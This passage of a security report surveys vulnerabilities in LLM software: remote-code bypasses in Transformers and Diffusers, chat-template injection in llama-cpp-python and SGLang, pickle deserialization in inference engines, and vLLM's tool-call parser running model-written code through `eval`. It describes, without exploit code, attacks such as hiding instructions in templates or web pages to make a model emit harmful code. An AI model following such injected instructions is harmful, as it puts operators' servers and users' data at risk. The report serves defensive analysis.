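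Since version 5.3.0, Transformers has ignored two internal fields in downloaded configurations and required `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection. Pluto Security points out that the first change is a denylist, which would miss any other dangerous field. The second is stronger because it applies where the code is loaded, whichever field named the kernel.

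Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports that it affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only on machines that also have the optional `kernels` package. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0, which is probably too broad, since Pluto Security traced the vulnerable route to a code change in 4.56.0. Hugging Face scored the flaw 7.8, below the 9.6 that Pluto Security had proposed. The lower score is based on classifying the attack as local, as are the scores for PyTorch's `.pt2` flaw.

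Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report, but the CVE didn't appear until 24 May. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in an item about kernels, without giving its severity or explaining what it allowed. A company that relies on CVEs to decide what to update would have had no reason to update urgently before then. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

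### Why 232 million downloads is not the number of exposed machines

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* gives the same figure for those versions "when the 'kernels' package was installed", but the count covers every download, whether or not the machine had `kernels`.

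The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, or 0.7% of the larger figure. Neither number measures how many installations an attacker could have exploited. Repeated automated downloads inflate both, but an engineer may download a package once, put it into a container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs) and run that image on hundreds of machines. Some users will also have installed `kernels` alongside an older or repaired version of Transformers. Even on a vulnerable machine, an attack required someone to load a malicious model.

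Pluto Security argues that the `kernels` condition concentrated the risk rather than reducing it. The package comes with the full installation of Transformers and with Hugging Face's reference container files, and the people most likely to have it are those who run models on GPUs, like the hypothetical company with eight GPUs. This is a good argument about who was exposed, but the condition must also have protected many ordinary users. That protection is weakening, because weekly downloads of `kernels` rose from about 30,000 to 270,000 while the flaw was open.

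### A check separated from the load in Diffusers

Zaban and Shani, researchers at the security company Zafran, gave the name FaceHugger to a group of flaws in Diffusers. An LLM operator could be exposed to them if its service also generates images.

Diffusers loaded a pipeline in two stages. A download function fetched the repository's files and, if it detected custom code, checked whether `trust_remote_code` allowed it. The loader then read the configuration again, determined which Python file it needed and imported that file without checking the setting. A publisher could therefore bypass the setting with any code that the download function missed but the loader found.

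The project's advisories describe five ways for this to happen, under three CVEs:

| Flaw | What the check examined | What the loader used | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | Nothing, since the user had requested no custom pipeline | A Python file whose name came from the missing request | An ordinary load |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration from a first download | The files from a second download | A change to the repository between the two |
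| CVE-2026-44513, two repositories | The file list of the model's repository | A pipeline from a different repository | A user who names the attacker's repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, local model and remote pipeline | Nothing, since the model was already on disk | A pipeline from Hugging Face | A user who names the attacker's repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, local model with custom parts | Nothing, since the model was already on disk | Python files stored with the model | A user who loads a copy of the attacker's model |

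CVE-2026-44827 was the easiest to exploit. When the user hadn't asked for a custom pipeline, the check correctly recognised `None`, Python's value for "nothing supplied". But the loader converted `None` to text and used it as a file name. If the repository contained a file with that name, Diffusers imported it. GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, adds that the configuration could look standard and the pipeline could still work normally.

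Although GCVE marks that copy as withdrawn on 7 May 2026, the report appears to be valid, since Tenable's *CVE-2026-44827* (2026) records the CVE's publication a week later. According to the advisory, the flaw needs its own number because it had a different cause and trigger from CVE-2026-44513, though the same repair fixed both.

CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. Diffusers first downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. Each request fetched the latest version unless the user had named an exact one, so a publisher who changed the repository between the two requests could get code past the check.

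OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) puts the gap at about half a second in local testing, while Zaban and Shani give 0.3 seconds. An attacker would find it very hard to hit the gap for one chosen victim, but with a popular repository needs to hit it for only one of many users. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, at evenly spread times, a single change to the repository would have about a 6% chance of falling in someone's half-second gap. Naming an exact version or already having all the files on disk closes the gap.

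The advisories classify only one of the three FaceHugger flaws as a timing problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) describes that flaw as a race between checking and use, while the advisories for the other two classify them as code injection. In two of the variants of CVE-2026-44513, Diffusers never called the download function, so a gap between two downloads can't explain them. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) gives a broader explanation that fits these cases better: the developers had put the check in the download function instead of where Diffusers loads the code. Some accounts still treat all the flaws as timing problems. The Hacker News, a security news site, traces every variant to the two separate requests, following a statement in Zaban and Shani's own summary.

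CVE-2026-44827 affected people who had never asked for a custom pipeline, although The Hacker News writes that the flaws affect anyone who loads a model "with custom pipelines". That description fits most cases of CVE-2026-44513.

Version 0.38.0 fixed all five problems by moving the check into the function that every custom code file has to pass through. This was better than repairing each route separately because it also covers undiscovered routes that load code through the same function. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May, both before the CVEs came out.

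### Code that changes after the user approves it

Zaban and Shani also found a weakness in Transformers that affects users who turn on `trust_remote_code`. A Hugging Face repository keeps a history of saved versions, called commits. Transformers normally records which commit the configuration came from and fetches the remaining files from the same one. On some loading routes, it lost that information before fetching the Python files, so it fetched the newest ones instead.

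A user could therefore read harmless code, approve it and then run different code. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new version of the file but runs the file anyway. A reputable publisher, or someone who had taken over that publisher's account, could briefly add malicious code and then delete it from the history. The timing is as difficult as in the Diffusers race, but more people might ignore the warning because they trust the publisher. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem.

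### An engine that overrode the setting

vLLM has its own option for remote code, which it should pass on whenever it uses Hugging Face's functions to load part of a model. In CVE-2026-27893, it didn't. The code for two model families, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, always told those functions that custom code was allowed, even if the operator had explicitly refused it. The affected calls loaded Nemotron's vision component and Kimi's image processor.

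The check in Hugging Face's library worked here, but vLLM passed it the wrong value. A company that searched its own programs for `trust_remote_code` would not have found the mistake, because it was in vLLM's code.

OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) lists vLLM versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0 as vulnerable. vLLM's developers had already fixed two similar flaws, one in how the engine read configurations and another in its startup. Neither fix covered the two model files, which loaded their components through separate code. The advisory recommends passing on the operator's choice and stopping with a clear error if a component needs custom code.

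Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes the same mistake in the same two files under a second number, so anyone counting vLLM's flaws by CVE would count this one twice. Rapid7 considers deployments of these two model families particularly exposed. Other operators may also be at risk, because the engine reads the model type from the configuration, and a publisher could perhaps label a malicious model as one of these families.

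### Chat templates are programs

Developers write chat templates in Jinja, a templating language also used to generate web pages in Python programs. The template has to supply the same markers as the model's training conversations, or the model works badly. A simple template goes through the messages in order, writes the user or assistant marker and the text for each one, and finishes with the marker that begins the model's reply. Longer templates may also insert tool descriptions or handle images.

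Rendering a template means producing the final text from it. While rendering, Jinja can read the properties of Python objects and call their functions, for example to remove extra spaces from a message. Python objects are linked to one another, so a template rendered without restrictions can start from an ordinary piece of text and follow these links to other parts of the running process, including functions that start other programs. This lets the template's author run arbitrary code. In web development, this is called server-side template injection.

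Jinja has a sandbox that blocks access to the properties that let a template run code. One version also prevents the template from changing the lists and dictionaries it receives. But developers have to choose the sandbox, and some LLM software rendered templates without it.

The first well-known case, CVE-2024-34359, was in llama-cpp-python, a package for running models in the GGUF format. A GGUF file holds the weights along with text about the model, including the chat template. GitLab explains that the package rendered this template without a sandbox whenever it built a prompt. The flaw affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, according to MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359*, and OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) gives it a severity score of 9.6. The victim only needed to download a single model file and had no Python files to approve.

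The same mistake appeared two years later in SGLang, an inference engine. CVE-2026-5760 concerns reranking, in which a model sorts documents by relevance to a query. An attacker could publish a GGUF model with a malicious template for somebody to load in SGLang. According to CERT/CC (the CERT Coordination Center), the attacker's code would then run when a request reached the reranking service, because SGLang rendered the template without a sandbox.

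Loading the model on a test machine would therefore reveal nothing, as with the malicious TensorFlow graphs. The attacker didn't have to send the reranking request, since a customer's ordinary query would also make SGLang render the template. CERT/CC considers servers open to untrusted networks the most exposed, probably because an attacker can send the request directly instead of waiting for a customer to send one.

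CERT/CC recommended Jinja's sandbox in its April 2026 warning. At the time, it had received no reply from SGLang's maintainers and knew of no patch. Secualive's *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese vulnerability notice from late May, lists version 0.5.11 as the fix.

In April, The Hacker News (2026) put both flaws in the same class and reported that vLLM had fixed a less severe template problem (score 6.5) in late 2025. Three projects have thus had problems handling templates from untrusted sources.

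Turning off `trust_remote_code` doesn't protect against a malicious template, because the setting covers Python files. The sandbox can keep a template away from the rest of the computer, but the template still controls the text the model receives. A malicious one could add a hidden instruction to every prompt, much like the altered tokenizer that Gao and colleagues describe.

### Safe weights in an unsafe repository

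None of these attacks requires malicious weight files. A publisher could copy a reputable laboratory's safetensors files unchanged and put the attack in the configuration. A scanner that checked only the weight files would correctly report them as safe, but loading the repository with a vulnerable version of Transformers would still be dangerous.

Checking the repository for Python files can also miss malicious code. In CVE-2026-4372, the attacker's code was in a second repository, and the model's own repository needed only an extra line of text. In the template attacks, the code was inside the GGUF file. An engineer who picks safe weights and leaves `trust_remote_code` off avoids the most obvious dangers, but still depends on how the installed software handles every other file in the download.

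## Can requests or network messages run code on a live LLM server?

Yes, both can. A request normally reaches the server as plain data, so an attacker must exploit a bug in the software that handles it to run code. Messages between the server's own processes have often been pickled Python objects, and an attacker may need only a connection to run code through them.

In the hypothetical company's chat service, a customer's message passes through a web front end, an input decoder, a scheduler and GPU workers. An output parser then checks the model's reply for tool calls. Researchers have found serious flaws at each of these steps in at least one product, though some only crash the server.

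### The web front end

Some operators put a gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, in front of their models. LiteLLM gives applications a single interface to many LLMs and stores the keys for them. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes how a web request could make this gateway start any program.

LiteLLM can connect models to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and it let users test a connection before saving it. The test request could contain a complete configuration for the tool server, including the command that starts it. LiteLLM ran that command on its own machine with the privileges of the gateway process. The test required a valid API key but didn't check for administrator rights, so someone with the most limited key could run any command.

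Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai later confirmed that an attacker didn't need the key if they also exploited a second flaw, CVE-2026-48710. This flaw let an attacker get past the login check in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses to handle requests. LiteLLM 1.83.7 lets only administrators use the test function and updates Starlette. By June 2026, CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw.

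This is command injection in OWASP's terms, because LiteLLM's own code started the program. No machine-learning function was involved. The attacker still gains access to the gateway, which holds the keys to every model behind it.

### Tensors in place of text

An LLM begins by converting each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. vLLM can let clients send embeddings directly, as a saved PyTorch tensor. The server opens the tensor with `torch.load`, so a client using this feature can reach the same loader as someone who publishes a model.

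vLLM's developers had turned `weights_only` on for these tensors, and the server checked that the result was a tensor with an expected type of number. Neither precaution covered the positions in a sparse tensor, a danger that PyTorch had added to its guide only the month before vLLM disclosed the flaw. vLLM next called `to_dense`, a PyTorch function that writes the values into a full-sized tensor, and a false position could make it write outside the tensor's memory.

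OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), a copy of vLLM's own advisory, lists versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 as vulnerable to this flaw, CVE-2025-62164, and gives it a severity score of 8.8. According to the advisory, a malicious tensor can crash the server and "potentially" lead to remote code execution. The claim about code execution is much weaker, because an attacker would also have to control what the stray write damages and know where that is in memory, and the advisory doesn't describe anyone doing this.

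The score is for an attacker who has an account, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the route as unauthenticated. Both can be right, because vLLM requires no login unless the operator sets one up.

vLLM's developers needed several attempts to repair the flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the original fix only turned the feature off by default, so an operator who turned it back on was still exposed to crashes. Version 0.13.0 added a check of the positions. The two advisories disagree about when PyTorch stopped making this check itself: the earlier one gives version 2.8.0 and the later one roughly version 2.0, with speed as the reason.

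vLLM switched the new check on through a setting that the whole process shares, and OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) reports that a request with several prompt parts could bypass the check when vLLM handled those parts at the same time. The flaw affected versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to 0.26.0. Its score is only 6.3, based on a limited loss of availability and no code execution, but it reopens the route that the 2025 advisory linked to possible code execution.

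GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes another flaw in the same feature, which lets a request crash vLLM when the model uses a particular method of tracking positions. The request doesn't run code, but the advisory still contains the template's sample sentence, which gives arbitrary code execution as an example of an impact. A keyword search for that phrase would find this flaw too, so defenders should read past an advisory's opening lines.

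### Videos and leaked addresses

vLLM's advisory on video decoding, CVE-2026-22778, makes the stronger claim that an attacker can execute arbitrary commands on the server. It describes two flaws that an attacker has to combine.

One is a leak of a memory address. When a client sent an invalid image, PIL, the Python library that opens images, produced an error message containing the address, and vLLM returned the message to the client. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. According to an estimate in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

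The other flaw was in a decoder for JPEG2000, an image format that can also appear inside videos. vLLM decodes videos with the libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg. A malicious file could make the decoder write past the end of its memory, and an attacker with the leaked address could use that write to change data that controls what the program does next. The tensor advisory describes a similar write but no address leak.

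GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, gives a severity score of 9.8 and lists vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected. A server is vulnerable only if it serves a model that accepts video. An API key didn't fully protect it, because vLLM processed input on one route before checking the key.

Engineers who update vLLM directly could install the fix in February 2026. Many companies get vLLM as part of a larger product, though, and have to wait for that product's vendor. NVD's record lists several Red Hat products as affected, and Red Hat was still adding references to its own security notices at the end of June.

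Some servers accept whole model files from clients, so a malicious client can attack them in most of the ways a model publisher could. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes an example in Ollama, a popular program for running LLMs on one's own computer. An attacker could upload a GGUF file whose stated data size was larger than its actual size. While converting the file, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied neighbouring memory into the new model, which the attacker could then send to their own server.

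That flaw, CVE-2026-7482, exposes data such as API keys and other users' conversations but doesn't let an attacker run code. Ollama 0.17.1 fixed it. The flaw's score of 9.1 is higher than the 8.8 for vLLM's tensor flaw, so operators can't tell from a score alone whether an attacker can take over the server.

### The scheduler and the GPU workers

By the time a request reaches the scheduler, it consists mainly of token numbers and settings. The scheduler decides which requests the GPUs process together. It also manages the KV cache, where the engine keeps intermediate results for text the model has already read so it doesn't have to recompute them. Requests that begin with the same text can share those results.

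In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this part of vLLM and SGLang with a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test inputs and watches for failures. Their fuzzer varies whole sequences of requests, including when each one starts, overlaps with another or gets cancelled, whereas most fuzzers vary one input at a time. The simulated attacker is an ordinary API client that sends only valid requests.

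A wrong answer is hard to recognise as a bug, because an LLM's output can change slightly between runs for harmless reasons. The fuzzer therefore repeats a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first position *p* where the new output *y′* differs from the original *y*. It then calculates

Δ = *L*ₚ(*y′*ₚ) − *L*ₚ(*y*ₚ),

where *L*ₚ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token at that position during the repeat. If the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is small, the two tokens were nearly tied and the fuzzer dismisses the difference. A large Δ suggests that something outside the request affected the original answer.

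After eight-hour runs on each engine with a small Qwen model, the researchers reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten of them and two received CVEs. The breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

- seven cases in which one request could affect another's output through the KV cache or similar shared state
- four severe slowdowns
- two crashes

In the clearest example of the first type, one user's answer contained a wrong value copied from another user's request. One slowdown in vLLM made other users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, then stopped their requests entirely. In SGLang, a mix of valid requests with and without LoRA adapters could crash the scheduler, sometimes long after the request that caused the problem.

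None of these failures runs code, but that is weak evidence that schedulers have no code-execution flaws, because the fuzzer sent no malformed data and looked for crashes, delays and altered output. The results are better evidence that customers who share a server aren't fully isolated from one another, even without code injection.

The scheduler then passes work to the GPU workers. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 9.8, in `MessageQueue.dequeue`, a vLLM function that takes messages from a queue between processes. In version 0.6.2, the function passed whatever it received from a socket directly to `pickle.loads`, Python's ordinary unpickling function. A customer can't supply an arbitrary pickle stream through a chat message, so an attacker would need to reach the socket itself.

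### Output that the server treats as code

An LLM requests a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in its reply. The engine's output parser finds this text and converts each argument to the right type, so that "8" becomes a number if the tool takes one. Each model family has its own format for tool calls, and vLLM has separate parsers for them.

vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, an LLM for programming, used Python's `eval` function to work out the type of any argument whose type was unknown. `eval` runs text as a Python expression, so if the model's reply contained harmful code as such an argument, vLLM executed it on the server.

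OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), which carries the text of vLLM's advisory GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw, lists three conditions for code execution. The operator must have turned on automatic tool calls and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool-call argument must have no type that the parser recognises. Versions from 0.10.0 up to but not including 0.10.1.1 were vulnerable, and the severity score is 8.8. The attack doesn't need memory corruption or guessed addresses, because `eval` runs code by design.

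The attacker also has to get the model to write the code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important instead of critical because the attacker needs valid login details. That rating is reasonable for a protected server used only by known staff, but less convincing for a public service where anyone can open an account. Someone who hides instructions in a web page might not need an account.

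Code injected through the Qwen3-Coder parser would run in the inference engine, rather than in the application as it does with the company's arithmetic feature. It would run there even if the application never executes anything the model writes.

### Applications that run what the model writes

This mistake has been more common in applications built around LLMs than in the engines. LLMSmith, a tool that researchers presented at the ACM CCS security conference in 2024, was an early attempt to find such cases systematically. It searched LLM application frameworks for paths leading from a user's question to a function that executes code. The researchers then tried the attacks on public applications.

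*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these flaws from ordinary ones in the same software. It calls a flaw "LLM-in-the-loop" if exploiting it depends on something the LLM does. A malicious model file that runs code during loading doesn't qualify, because the attack works without any output from the model.

They started with 230 open-source projects from huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities. Five security researchers reviewed each one by hand and kept 116 for a dataset called LiLCVE. In 41 of these the LLM was a necessary part of the attack:

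| What the software does with the model's output or decision | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Runs code or expressions that the model wrote | 20 |
| Runs database queries that the model wrote | 7 |
| Carries out an action or tool call that the model chose | 7 |
| Displays the output unsafely, for example on a web page | 4 |
| Parses the output unsafely or passes it to the wrong function | 3 |

vLLM's Qwen3-Coder flaw is in the last group. The largest group includes a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, whose `LLMMathChain` had a model write code to solve mathematical problems. The company's arithmetic feature has the same design. In another case, an attacker could get Langroid, a framework for LLM agents, to put a malicious expression in a plan for searching a table. The data library pandas then evaluated the expression, which could let the attacker run commands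 on the machine.

The other 75 vulnerabilities in the dataset are conventional flaws in LLM software. That number is probably a poor measure of how common such flaws are. The researchers excluded 2,772 records as unrelated to LLMs, but their definition of a conventional flaw is broad enough to include any vulnerability in an LLM-based system. The count of 41 is more useful because the researchers traced the LLM's role in each of those attacks.

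Just over half of the 41 flaws (51.2%) are critical. This share is 15.5% higher than for conventional flaws in LLM software according to the paper's abstract, but 28.8% higher according to the main text, possibly because the main text averages several datasets. Both figures support the view that running a model's output is dangerous. But a severity score mostly describes the damage from a successful attack, and a model may refuse to write what the attacker wants. The paper's tests for these flaws replayed fixed model outputs to get consistent results, so they don't measure how often a real model would comply.

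Ma and colleagues also asked AI programming agents to repair the flaws, using five agents with four models each. The agents' success rate was on average 10.8% lower for flaws involving an LLM than for conventional ones. Of the 20 combinations, 16 repaired no flaws in at least one category. Many patches either blocked the attack but broke the feature, or kept the feature working but left it vulnerable. People face this difficulty too, because a feature that runs the model's calculations has to keep running some code.

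### Why workers accepted pickled messages

A large model's workers constantly exchange requests, settings and descriptions of tensors. Pickle can convert almost any of these Python objects into bytes, and ZeroMQ, a fast messaging library, can carry the bytes between processes or machines. ZeroMQ's Python package has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, so engineers who use it don't have to design a message format.

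Anyone who can connect to such a socket can do whatever someone who writes a pickle file can do. In 2024 the security company Oligo found this combination in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications with its Llama models, where the sockets had no authentication. Oligo then found nearly identical code in several inference engines. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) attributes the similarity partly to copying. One vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

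Lumelsky doesn't think the developers were careless. Open-source AI projects compete on speed and often borrow each other's components, and the documentation for functions such as `recv_pyobj` rarely warns about security. The projects responded differently:

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine design the default in May 2025 |
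| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a trusted sender in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format, in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None at the time | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None at the time | Left the flaw in place as of November 2025 |

These repairs don't offer equal protection. Replacing pickle with a data format stops senders from naming functions to call, unless other code restores that ability. NVIDIA's check uses a secret key shared by the workers, so someone without the key can no longer send messages, but an attacker who takes over one worker might still be able to attack the others. vLLM's change helps only operators who use the new design.

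Oligo recorded demonstrations of remote code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. There is less evidence about the flaw's origin. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but Lumelsky documents copying only from vLLM to SGLang, and from both to Max Server. Meta's and vLLM's developers may have independently chosen the same convenient method. The Hacker News also lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

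Lumelsky reports thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so most of these sockets may be unrelated to LLMs. The count also doesn't show how many receivers use pickle. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack.

### The same flaw in newer software

Fixing one socket in vLLM didn't protect others. vLLM can use Mooncake, a separate system, to share the KV cache between machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) describes unsafe deserialization on a Mooncake socket that listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, which vLLM 0.8.0 fixed. Six weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) described pickled messages sent over unsecured sockets in the same integration and gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Operators who had installed 0.8.0 to fix the first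 flaw were still exposed to the second until 0.8.5. Neither flaw affected servers that didn't use Mooncake.

In 2026, Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* reported three more flaws in SGLang, two of which let an attacker run code without logging in. CVE-2026-3059 affects servers that expose SGLang's feature for generating images and other media to the network. CVE-2026-3060 affects those that expose its disaggregation feature, which divides the work on a request between separate servers. The third flaw, CVE-2026-3989, is in a tool for replaying crash records, so it involves files rather than live messages. SGLang's maintainers hadn't responded when Orca Security published the report, and there was no official patch.

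According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, LMDeploy, another inference engine, unpickled each incoming message before checking whether the result was the expected type of object. By then, any function named in the message had already run. The caller could also control which peer LMDeploy received these messages from, so blocking incoming connections to the internal port may not be enough. The vulnerability has a score of 9.3 and affects versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0.

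OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) describes the same pattern in ktransformers, an engine whose scheduler accepted pickled messages on all network interfaces in versions up to 0.6.3. In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) reported a critical deserialization flaw in ModelTC's LightLLM. The flaw belongs to the same broad family, but its classification doesn't show whether an attacker needs access to an internal port.

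One of these flaws was in LMCache, which stores KV caches outside the inference engine so that several processes or machines can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, LMCache receives messages over ZeroMQ in the msgpack format, which Modular had adopted as a safe replacement for pickle. But msgpack lets programs define extra types, and LMCache used one of them to carry a pickled object. An attacker could therefore put a pickle stream inside a msgpack message, and LMCache would unpickle it before its request-handling code started.

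The LMCache flaw, CVE-2026-105192, became public in early October 2026. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that it had no fix. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 as vulnerable. vuln.today's *Lmcache* now marks the flaw as patched. Operators should use 0.5.6 or later.

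By default, the vulnerable socket accepts connections only from the same machine. An operator has to change this to share a cache between machines, which is a common reason to use LMCache. The official container images run LMCache as root, the account with full administrative rights, so an attacker would start with more privileges than LMCache needs. vuln.today reported no known public exploit code.

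Updating to fix that flaw may still leave LMCache exposed to another. vuln.today also lists CVE-2026-107204, which affects versions through 0.5.5 and has a score of 9.3, and doesn't mark it as having a patch. LMCache's internal web interface can run scripts without requiring a login, and an attacker can bypass the restrictions on what those scripts may do. The attack works only if the operator has enabled that interface and made it reachable over the network.

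Another LMCache flaw, CVE-2026-107206, involves a management interface that accepts connections from any network by default. Anyone who can reach it can read the process's stored credentials and delete cached data. An operator who restricted the ZeroMQ socket could easily have overlooked this interface.

### Which flaws need an internal port

The attacker's access differs a great deal between these flaws, even where the severity scores are similar:

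| Flaw | What the attacker has to reach | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | The gateway's web interface, with a key or a way around it | Code execution |
| vLLM tensors, CVE-2025-62164 | The public API, with prompt embeddings enabled | Crash, with code execution possible |
| vLLM video, CVE-2026-22778 | The public API of a server with a video model | Code execution |
| vLLM tool parser, CVE-2025-9141 | The model, through a request or other text it reads | Code execution |
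| vLLM with Mooncake | An internal port | Code execution |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | An internal port of the affected feature | Code execution |
| LMDeploy | The connection between peers, which a caller can influence | Code execution |
| ktransformers, CVE-2026-63767 | An internal port | Code execution |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | An internal port | Code execution |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-107204 | The internal web interface | Code execution |

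Exploiting the flaws in Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server also requires access to a ZeroMQ socket. Blocking outside access to internal ports would therefore stop most of the pickle attacks, but not a malicious video or a harmful tool call. Code injected through a video could then attack the internal ports from the API server.

TensorFlow's server for distributed jobs carries the same risk by design, because it runs any graph it receives without requiring a login. Its developers warn operators to use it only on a trusted network, but this behavior has no CVE that a vulnerability scanner could report to operators who miss the warning.

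Operators also can't rely on keeping their choice of engine secret. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) shows that a client can often identify the engine from the model's answers alone. Engines perform the same arithmetic in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a word. The researchers trained a classifier on answers from 30 combinations of engines, hardware and attention software.

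When the servers always chose the most likely token, the classifier identified the engine every time, and about ten prompts were enough for reliable results. With more random sampling, its average accuracy was 76% to 80%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four engines. The attacker must already know the model and its system prompt and have reference copies of the possible setups, so the method is impractical against closed services such as OpenAI's. The engine is much easier to identify when a company runs a well-known open-weight model on vLLM or SGLang, and an attacker who knows the engine can look up its published flaws.

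## How common are these attacks outside research?

Confirmed malicious models are rare on public hubs, but the studies that count them don't measure how many people the models have harmed. In the newest large scan, Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, or about one in 2,600. They found none among another 40,000 from ModelScope and Kaggle.

Some published figures are thousands of times larger, usually because they count something else. A file in an unsafe format could carry an attack but usually doesn't. A flagged file matches a scanner's rules for risky content. A file is confirmed malicious when researchers have examined or run it and judged its code harmful. A victim is someone whose machine has run that code.

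### Unsafe formats in use

*DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular new repositories on Hugging Face and found that 929 of them (9.3%) still contained pickle-based files, 9,544 in total. The researchers looked for 13 file extensions that may indicate pickle, then relied on Hugging Face's scan results or checked the files themselves.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found that a much higher share of models, over 55%, used pickle-based formats. It examined 705,991 model repositories in July 2024, nearly everything then public on Hugging Face. Pickle's share has probably fallen since then, but these figures can't establish by how much because the newer one covers popular new repositories, while the older one covers models of every age, including many that hardly anyone downloads.

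Old models can also stay popular for years. *PickleBall* (2025) tracked repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads until March 2025 and found that pickle models were still common, with monthly downloads increasing. In some of those downloads, nobody opened a pickle file, because a repository may offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, and the Transformers library prefers safetensors.

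In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) classified 59% of 22,834 model files from the 4,023 most downloaded repositories in March 2024 as unsafe. However, they counted only the safetensors format as safe, so the 59% includes ONNX models and NumPy arrays, which can run pickled code only if the user turns on a setting. Pickle-based files made up about 38% of the total.

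Casey and colleagues also reported that 96% of the files they tested were "exploitable". They inserted a harmless payload into 10,528 files and loaded them. In 10,096 cases the payload created a small text file, as intended, and most failures were due to missing software libraries. The experiment shows that someone who can rewrite such a file can nearly always make it run code, but not that anyone had done so.

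The 96% also includes 1,901 ONNX files, which didn't run the payload when loaded. The researchers stored instructions in each file's descriptive text and executed that text themselves, so an attacker would have to persuade the victim to do the same. The success rate for pickle-based files alone was still 95%. It would be much lower today for users with default settings, since PyTorch 2.6 and later should block this kind of payload.

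### Files that a scanner has flagged

*4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, has the largest count of flagged models. The company has scanned models for Hugging Face since October 2024. By 1 April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models.

Protect AI's figures aren't a count of attacks, because the company treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". Its scanner may therefore flag a researcher's custom layer as well as malware. The larger figure counts issues, and there were nearly seven for each flagged model. Protect AI doesn't say how many of the 51,700 flagged models it confirmed as malicious.

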